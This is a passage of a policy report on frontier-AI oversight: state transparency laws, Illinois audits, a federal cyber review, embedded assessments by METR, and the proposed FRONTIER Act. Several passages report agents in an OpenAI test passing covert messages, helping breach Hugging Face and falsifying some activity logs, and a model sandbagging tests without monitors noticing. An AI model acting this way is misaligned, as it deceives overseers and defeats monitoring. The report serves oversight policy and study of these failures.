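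The developer also has to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. A large developer's report summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The duty applies only on release, so Alder would owe no transparency report on Model C while only its staff used it. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, provided they describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

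### What developers report in private

The states learn about models like Model C through confidential reports. New York and Illinois require large developers to send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another agreed schedule. New York's reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and Illinois's go to the state's emergency management agency. California imposes a similar duty, and its reports go to the Office of Emergency Services.

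Developers must also report critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days after discovery, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours once the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. All three require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death. If the Hugging Face breach had counted as a critical safety incident, and the reporting period had started with OpenAI's security alert on 19 July, the report would have been due by 22 July in New York and Illinois and by 3 August in California.

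The breach might not have counted, however, because most of the qualifying events involve death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. One category in the New York and Illinois laws requires no injury. It covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did leave each other messages in environments that were supposed to prevent communication. Lawyers could argue over whether that was deception and whether it raised the risk of a catastrophe enough to qualify.

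Employees can give regulators information that does not depend on what the company chooses to write. Illinois bars developers from punishing staff who work on safety incidents for telling the state about a violation or a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also let those employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and must share the reports with directors every quarter. California also protects whistleblowers, but New York's act has no section on them.

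The purpose limit weakens once a report reaches New York's office, which can share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies at its discretion. The act does not require those bodies to use them only for preventing catastrophic harm. The reports stay exempt from public-records requests. Illinois lets officials send incident reports to the governor, the legislature, federal authorities and appropriate state agencies, but they must first give strong consideration to trade secrets and security.

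### What the states cannot do

None of the three laws lets a state official enter a developer's premises, test a model or demand its weights. None provides for an order to halt a training run or withdraw a model. When a large developer breaks the rules, the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty. The maximum in New York and Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's is $1 million per violation.

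A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. They may worry more about public embarrassment than about the fine.

New York's original RAISE bill would have let the attorney general read a developer's unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Legislators dropped that right when they aligned the bill with California's law. The two laws still differ because New York's new office can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The office may consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks directly or to supply more information after an incident. All of the act's examples concern information, so the office could probably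 obtain more of it without gaining any power to inspect.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contacts. Neither act gives the regulator grounds to reject a developer because its models seem dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

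States can still use their other laws. The New York and Illinois acts preserve existing legal remedies, although neither lets private citizens sue for violations of the act itself. California's attorney general went to court in November to seek changes at OpenAI. In a separate class action over the Hugging Face breach, the plaintiffs rely on California's computer fraud law, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Both cases began after the harm, and only a judge could issue an order in either.

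### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, its main addition to the California and New York laws is that developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year. This duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

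The audit covers compliance with Section 10 of the act, which requires developers to publish and follow a framework, issue transparency reports, send the state summaries of internal-use risks, and avoid misleading statements. The rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check compliance with them. However, a framework has to describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, and the auditor has to check whether the developer did what it described.

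The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules, explain any material departures and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. The rest of the report covers who took part in the audit, any conflicts of interest they had, the methods they used and the information they saw. The lead auditor must sign it.

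The Illinois General Assembly did not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough, so an auditor could truthfully certify that Alder had followed a weak plan. The assessment of internal controls goes somewhat further, since the auditor could find that nobody at Alder had the authority to stop an unsafe experiment, even if the framework never promised that anybody would have it.

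Auditors can see all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require them to read documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. It chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Lawmakers elsewhere have begun to address who may conduct audits. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes new California measures on auditing standards and a register of auditors, and a Virginia study of licensing.

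Within 30 days of receiving the full report, the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. If the officials ask for more, they still get a version with the permitted redactions. The act exempts any unredacted report the state holds from public-records requests, so legislators evidently thought the state might obtain one, but they gave it no explicit right to demand one. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

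This arrangement gives a private firm a right of examination that the state lacks. Officials learn whether the developer complied but cannot see all the evidence. There may be a good reason to withhold a security weakness from the public, but redacting it also hides it from the agency responsible for emergencies.

### California's first year

SB 53 has been in force the longest of the three state laws. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes it as a way to learn about AI risks before writing stricter rules. Legislators may entrench bad policies if they act early and leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and the state is supposed to check what they say.

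The report calls the law a critical first step and argues that more should follow. It recommends that California build up the organisations that can evaluate models and assess companies, ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It lists the choice of companies, the level of detail required in frameworks, and the sorting of incident reports among the important early decisions.

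The Hugging Face breach supports their concern about incidents. A law designed to gather evidence did not require a report on the breach, and California learned of it only because the companies announced it. The state might not learn of a similar escape that stayed inside a developer's network.

California's power to check what companies report is also weaker than the phrase "trust but verify" suggests. The state can punish false statements and hear from whistleblowers, but SB 53 gives it no right to run its own tests. Even if the state hired better experts, they would have only the company's documents to examine.

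Some of the report's contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, and Michael Chen is at the California office that receives developers' reports. Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, is now at OpenAI. Their new jobs are relevant, though the report's main recommendations would increase scrutiny of AI companies.

### The voluntary federal review

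Federal officials can examine a model only if its developer agrees. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It told officials to create classified tests of how well AI models can carry out or support cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model's abilities make it a "covered frontier model".

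A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Since the partners also get the model before the public, the government may see it well before its public release.

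The review covers one model at a time and only its cyber abilities, so being able to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model for review. The order protects confidentiality and intellectual property, and it rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. It sets no penalty for declining, but developers may still hesitate to refuse because the government restricted two Anthropic models under export-control law that same month.

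Outsiders have struggled to judge how the review works. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reports that an official said in August that the voluntary framework was final. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House had still not published it by 10 September. Keeping the tests themselves secret is easier to defend, because a published list of the most dangerous cyber tasks might help attackers or let developers train their models to avoid designation.

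The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement because the NSA both helps set the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, and that the government's standards institute publish criteria for trusted partners. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. Involving them would take extra time, and the government has at most 30 days.

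On 30 September the White House announced further commitments from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to independent audits and stronger internal controls, with a board committee at each company to review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The commitments cover company governance, which the executive order does not, but they give the government no right to see an audit.

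### The laws side by side

The table compares the five regimes by the strength and coverage of the regulator's rights. In Illinois, the private auditor has a stronger right to examine than the state does.

| Regime | Applies from | Strength of the regulator's rights | Coverage | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2026 (enforcement powers) | To be told, to examine and to stop | Mainly a named model, plus systems and company documents needed to assess it | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
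| California SB 53 | January 2026 | To be told | The company's frontier models, including internal use | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | To be told, with power to require more information | The company's frontier models, including internal use | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | To be told, including a redacted audit report | The company's frontier models, including internal use, and its related controls | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
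| Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 | To examine, if the developer agrees | One model with advanced cyber abilities | None |

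## What should auditors be allowed to see?

From 2028, Illinois will let auditors hired by developers see all the materials reasonably needed to check compliance. Six companies have each promised the White House to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, but their agreement does not specify what that auditor may see. Access determines what an audit can prove. An evaluator who tests a model over the internet can learn how it performs on a set of tasks, but not whether anyone at the company reads the alerts when it misbehaves.

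### Four kinds of examination

Most outside evaluations of frontier models have tested them through an interface, according to a paper on embedded assessments by Charnock and colleagues at the research centre GovAI. The developer gives an evaluator, who sets tasks and records the results, a remote connection to some version of the model. These tests can establish that a model has a dangerous ability, but they are weaker evidence that it lacks one, because a model may hold back. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when prompted to, could deliberately do badly on tests without its monitors noticing.

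Interface tests also reveal little about what happens inside the company. On 26 June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a summary of its pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. Two weeks later, agents running that model helped break into Hugging Face. METR could not have learned from interface tests that OpenAI's monitoring did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations where the attack began.

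A compliance review, like the audit that Illinois will require, can show whether a developer followed its published framework but not whether the framework was good enough. Reviewers read internal records and question staff, but even an accurate figure can mislead them. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of traffic in one category of internal activity went unmonitored. A reviewer could have confirmed that number without learning that a whole class of tests had no such monitoring.

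An organisational audit examines how the whole company manages risk. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the company's practices against regulations and industry best practice. They warn against "abstraction errors", which means drawing conclusions about the company from one component. An organisational auditor might discover that Alder, the invented developer, tests Model A carefully but has put nobody in charge of the unreleased Model C. But covering so much ground leaves less time for each system, so the auditor might read the monitoring policy and interview the people who run it without trying to get past a monitor.

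Evaluators in an embedded assessment usually work in the developer's offices with permissions like those of its own staff, and they can test safeguards while the company is using them. METR described one weakness it found at Anthropic as "highly non-obvious" to anybody without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure, so a remote evaluator would probably have missed it. Embedded evaluators can prove that a safeguard fails, but their findings apply only to the systems they examined in the weeks they were there.

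### AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor took on trust. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this.

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the auditor can speak to | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The peak of practice in January 2026 |
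| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company, as well as particular systems | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Access to the full range of relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | The company's systems, processes and risks as a whole | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough access to check for deception by the company | Whether the company has deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

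Auditors could be allowed to examine a model's internal workings, its training process, records of how the company allocates its computing power, and documents on how it makes safety decisions, and to interview staff. Brundage and colleagues want access to increase with the scope of the audit and the level of assurance. Computing records would probably matter most in the most demanding audits. An auditor who could account for every chip would have a way to detect a hidden training run, whereas documents and interviews come from the people who might be hiding it.

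Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI generally. Several work at organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they are recommending more of the kind of work their employers do. The group acknowledges that nobody can yet perform the audits at the top of its scale.

AAL-4 concerns deception by the company, but auditors may also need to guard against deception by its models. Outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack reviewed agents' activity records and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. A developer could therefore cooperate honestly and still hand over inaccurate logs. METR argued in October that companies should protect the tools that record agents' activity as carefully as their most security-critical systems.

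### The first embedded assessments

The first embedded assessment took place at Anthropic in March 2026. David Rein, a METR employee, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Rein substantial access to internal systems and information, and that Anthropic staff answered questions throughout. Rein found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6.

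One outsider found faults that Anthropic's own staff had missed, though the company's broad conclusions held up. The review was narrow, however. Charnock and colleagues point out that METR does not mention, in its account, any test of what happens after a monitor raises an alert, such as whether a person reviews it in time. METR also describes no formal procedure that would have applied if Anthropic had refused to fix a fault. In at least one case, Anthropic repaired a gap in its monitoring within 24 hours without needing pressure.

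The next assessment followed the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days in July and August. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes their terms and the gaps in their evidence in unusual detail.

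OpenAI agreed on 29 July that the investigators would answer seven questions. These covered which models took part, what their instructions, actions and reasoning were, whether they concealed anything or worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test's design had encouraged their behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs. The investigators could therefore explain how the agents behaved, but not whether OpenAI had made a repeat less likely.

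They also lacked some of the access they wanted. They could not run the internal model that was the main driver of the attack, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not run it either. They could not retrieve data from OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and had to request it. For the first two visits, the company supplied about 285 records of agents' activity, found by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third visit it supplied 1,196 records, found by a simple search for agents that had used the shared message board.

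OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. It invited the investigators back twice, and they substantially revised their report each time. If OpenAI had kept to the two-day plan, the investigators would have had to rely on a much smaller set of records, assembled by the company under investigation.

Even the fuller set lacked up to a tenth of the relevant activity. The three investigators could not read it all, so they handed much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Those agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and the investigators could not rule out that the agents had lied. The investigators did conclude that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to want to learn how the test was scored more than to steal its answers.

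Later assessments have lasted longer. On 22 October METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found new vulnerabilities. Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

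### Scope and access

These assessments are voluntary, so evaluators have only the rights that a developer grants them by contract. Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an assessment into seven questions: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long the assessment lasts, when it takes place, which terms govern the work, what evaluators publish, and whom they alert to a serious problem. Their recommended answers could serve as contract clauses.

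The scope clause would cover at least how internal agents are monitored, what those agents can access, and whether models behave as their developer intends, which is called alignment. Evaluators would check whether anyone acts on a monitor's alerts. To study alignment, they would test versions of a model saved during training and ask researchers whether they expect today's methods to still work in three, six and twelve months.

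Because this scope is not tied to a named model, evaluators at Alder could study Model C from early in its training. Charnock and colleagues treat the three subjects as a minimum and would like evaluators to also examine how developers protect model weights and whether they comply with any future agreement to slow development.

They recommend that evaluators see what the developer's own staff see when they do similar risk assessments, or what its senior alignment researchers see. This would include access to live systems, people and documents, so that evaluators can check each against the others. For example, an incident log might show that staff closed an alert in an hour, but the engineer who closed it might explain that nobody had investigated. Evaluators could ask for more access as questions arose, and the developer would have to grant the request or give them a specific reason for refusing.

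Parity gives both sides a workable test. The evaluator can read any log that Alder's risk team can read, but not payroll records if that team has no access to them. However, parity also limits the evaluator to what the staff used for comparison can access. It would not have let the investigators at OpenAI run the internal model, because OpenAI's researchers could not run it. The duty to explain a refusal matters more in such a case, since the evaluators could at least publish the reason.

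Developers may object that evaluators will learn trade secrets. Someone who works in the office for months can overhear conversations and learn how engineers approach problems, and redaction can't undo that. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned laptops, logs of what evaluators open, limits on taking copies away, separate rooms for unrelated work, and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. They argue that with strict enough rules, evaluators could pose less risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to join a competitor immediately.

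Remote access also carries risks, because evaluators need credentials that someone could steal. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models earlier in the year and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they obtained no sensitive information. Auditors can probably inspect the most sensitive material more safely at the developer's office.

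### Length, timing and cost

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, because developers change their models and safeguards too often for a single visit to give lasting assurance. Evaluators who stay can also check that a fix works. Where a continuous presence is not yet possible, they suggest regular visits that end when the evaluators have answered their questions, with further visits after serious incidents or major changes.

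They see problems with the other arrangements. If a developer decides each time whether to invite evaluators, it may invite them only when it expects good results. A fixed schedule gives staff time to tidy up beforehand. A trigger such as a sharp rise in a model's abilities may be visible only inside the company, so the evaluators would depend on the developer to tell them. Unannounced visits would prevent this tidying, but a developer needs some notice to vet visitors and prepare their access.

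Continuous assessment is expensive. Over six days, the investigators at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of computing at customer prices, which the company supplied free. A developer also has to assign engineers, security staff and lawyers to help. OpenAI wrote after the Hugging Face attack that it had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". An assessment that prevented one such incident might pay for itself, but nobody can know in advance that it will.

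The shortage of evaluators is a harder problem than the cost. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months, which can pay for more staff, but training them takes time. If every leading developer wanted a team of six, as Anthropic has, evaluators would have to drop other work or bring in people with much less experience of frontier systems.

### Redaction and legal exposure

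If an evaluator can see everything but publish nothing, its work may help the developer improve, but the public has no way to judge the developer. Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed public report at least every quarter, the same interval California usually sets for confidential reports on internal use. The report would give evidence as well as conclusions, and list any recommendations the developer had not yet carried out. The developer would publish a response, with a timetable for the changes it accepted and reasons for rejecting the others.

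Before publication, the developer could correct errors and remove sensitive information, but it could not remove a finding for being embarrassing. The evaluator would keep editorial control and would state whether any redaction affected the conclusions, because readers could not judge this without seeing the redacted material.

OpenAI's terms in August were much looser. Wijk and colleagues had a guaranteed right to describe only the general scope and terms of their work, and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. They report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except in places they marked, one of which concerned how the company had trained and used the internal model. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in places after hearing OpenAI's comments. OpenAI seems to have used its power with restraint, though the contract did not require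 it to.

Anthropic's October terms are closer to the recommendation. METR can publish without prior approval, and CNA reports that the permitted redactions include customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had earlier proposed also allowing redactions of "commercially sensitive" information. That phrase is risky in a contract because almost any serious safety failure is commercially sensitive. His proposal did rule out removing findings merely because they were unfavourable.

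Developers also worry about creating evidence for lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues cite the bank Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI, and a lawyer in such a case would want to read an evaluator's notes. A contract could not stop a court from ordering evaluators to hand over their records, but it could require them to tell the developer about any legal demand for the records and to ask the court to keep sensitive parts confidential.

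Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will largely have to bear this risk, since an examination that could never reveal wrongdoing would be of little use. But while assessments remain voluntary, a careful developer that invites evaluators may expose itself to more lawsuits than a careless one that refuses. They discuss one remedy, an exit clause that would let a developer withdraw before the findings appear. This might persuade more companies to take part, but it would also let them suppress the worst results. Requiring every large developer to accept an assessment would remove the careful developer's disadvantage without letting companies suppress results.

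### Independence and escalation

Evaluators can lose their independence through money, future jobs or familiarity. METR did not take payment from OpenAI for the August investigation, which removes the most obvious incentive to be lenient. But a developer that dislikes one report can still decline to host the next assessment. Evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff for months may also become reluctant to criticise them.

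Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, disclosing conflicts of interest and forbidding payments that depend on the findings. The drawback of rotation is that each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems. Where there are too few evaluators to rotate, an evaluator's colleagues who do not work at the developer could review the findings. Brundage and colleagues go further on payment, urging research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A contractual right to return would also help, because the developer could not punish a critical report by refusing to invite the auditor back.

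Evaluators also need someone to whom they can report serious problems. Under the GovAI proposal, they would report to a named senior employee responsible for safety, and then to the board or a similar body if that person did too little. At OpenAI that body could be the Safety and Security Committee, and at Anthropic the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. Charnock and colleagues would eventually let evaluators take the most serious unresolved cases to a government body, in a largely unredacted report. They concede that developers may resist such a clause while assessments are voluntary.

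### Staff who speak to evaluators

Evaluators learn much of what they know from employees. Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who helped them understand how the company had assembled its data. Staff can also reveal that a written procedure isn't followed in practice, but they will be less willing to if they think they could lose their jobs for it.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was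 the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee may have permission to speak to an evaluator and still break a rule about what to share or how to send it. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without knowing what the researchers disclosed and what the rules said. But whichever side is right, colleagues who cannot tell what was allowed may decide to say less to evaluators.

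GovAI's September proposal only partly deals with this problem. Its legal protections mainly cover evaluators. The developer would promise not to sue them for good-faith work within the agreed scope, and they could report serious wrongdoing without retaliation. Employees who answer evaluators' questions need a similar promise. Illinois's whistleblower rules may not protect employees who talk to METR, because the rules cover staff who report to the state and METR is a private organisation.

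A contract could name the channels through which staff may speak to evaluators, and bar the developer from punishing anyone who uses them in good faith. It could also let employees speak without a manager present. The developer could still discipline someone who sent model weights to a personal account or passed on a customer's data. Clear rules would also protect the company by letting it show that a dismissal had nothing to do with a conversation the contract allowed.

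### What the developers have promised

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators with ongoing access, desks in its offices and company laptops. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access, but Charnock and colleagues describe only Amodei's commitment as ongoing. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Anthropic's agreement with METR the following month put much of Amodei's promise into practice. No law requires the arrangement, so Anthropic could presumably still end it.

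The White House accord, which six companies signed on 29 September, covers more developers in less detail. Besides the outside audits and board committees, it calls for each company to have an internal team that checks the controls on its models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The controls must cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to systems in unintended ways.

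The signatories set deadlines at a meeting with the administration on 3 December. Each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each should have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The promise about directors is weaker, because the White House said only that each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by 31 January, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026).

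The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the agreement puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, and neither names the auditors nor sets detailed standards for what they must test. Under the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), auditors are to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". That is close to a compliance review, and the accord would not require anyone to check whether a control was strong enough.

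A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring METR to work in its offices all year, or by hiring a consultancy to read its policies for a week. The accord gives the auditor no stated right to see live systems, speak to staff or publish anything. The timing is also awkward, because each company has to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, and it will write those standards itself. Stan reports that the auditors have no set deadline for finishing.

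## Should private bodies decide whether a developer is safe enough?

If an auditor finds that Alder left a monitor switched off, Alder may face no consequence except embarrassment. Some American proposals would give a private body's judgement more force. The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill (H.R. 9925) that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July. Under the bill, licensed private firms would judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are good enough. Rival proposals would give that job to an industry body, to competing private regulators or to insurers.

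### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish a safety framework; register; hire an auditor every year |
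| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The financial tests cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates. Developers in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the lower tiers. The spending test counts only spending on AI development, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's does. Anthropic, which spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026 alone, would easily meet the top spending test.

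However, a developer must exceed both financial thresholds to leave the lowest tier. A laboratory that spent $12 billion on research but sold nothing would stay there, with no auditor or verifier. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if dangerous models became cheap to build, Congress would have to amend the act to cover their developers.

Like the Illinois audit, the bill's annual audit would check whether the developer followed its own framework. But the bill would also have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would make it harder for a developer to pass by promising little. Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million. In exchange, the bill would stop states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. The *Section-by-Section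 Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets.

### Who licenses the verifiers

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license independent verification organizations. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would keep them current, how it would prescribe and check repairs, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate.

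The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the verifier seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence or used methods that technology had made obsolete. A verifier could also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. It would have a defence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

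Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill because it licenses verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. A test that is hard for models when Congress passes the bill might be useless a year later, and a verifier could replace it without waiting for Congress.

The standard verifiers would apply is less technical than this argument suggests. Under the bill, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Read literally, this test is permissive. A 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster has an expected cost of $1 billion, so a model with expected benefits of $5 billion would pass. Regulations might set a stricter test, but private firms would weigh economic gains against deaths under the bill as written. Skill in testing models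 does not qualify them to make that choice for the public.

Verifiers would have access to unredacted records, systems and staff. Their work would cover internal use, so a verifier at Alder could study the unreleased Model C. They would report at least every six months to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not soften the report before the Under Secretary saw it. The government could also demand the full report and the evidence behind it, a right Illinois does not explicitly have over its audits.

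### What follows a negative finding

Suppose that on 1 March Alder received a report that its monitoring of Model C was too weak. By 15 March Alder would have to describe in writing what it had done or planned to do about it. The verifier would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that response was enough. By 31 March Alder would have to send the Under Secretary a report that included the opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original assessment.

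If the verifier still thought the monitoring too weak, Alder could probably keep using Model C. The section on verification sets fines for developers that refuse access or fail to file their responses, but it does not expressly require them to make the recommended repairs. The Under Secretary might be able to create that requirement, because the licensing rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". However, that phrase could refer to repairs by a developer or by a verifier that wants to keep its licence.

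The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to check the repairs or the original findings. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then restrict the model. The bill does not clearly address dangers that are serious but not imminent. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* makes the same complaint, that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events.

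Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model of verification, welcomed the bill but asked for the same gap to be closed by letting the government push companies to fix weaknesses early. So even the model's main advocate thinks private judgements need government power to back them. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that the bill may also act too late because it does not require developers to keep records as events happen. A verifier that arrives after an incident would have to reconstruct it from whatever the company kept.

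### Where the bill stands

The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. In late November he still hoped to pass the summer's AI legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Any bill that has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced.

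Democrats will control both chambers in January, and Trahan is already rewriting the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that the changes she outlined on 19 November would expand independent verification and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the revised bill would leave stronger state laws in force, and that its full text was still unpublished on 29 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not accepted the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

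The power to order corrections would fill the largest gap in the July text. It would also make a verifier's adverse opinion the first step towards a binding order. But passage is uncertain. At a Washington event on 1 December, a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate both doubted that Congress would enact a comprehensive AI law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

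### An industry body on the FINRA pattern

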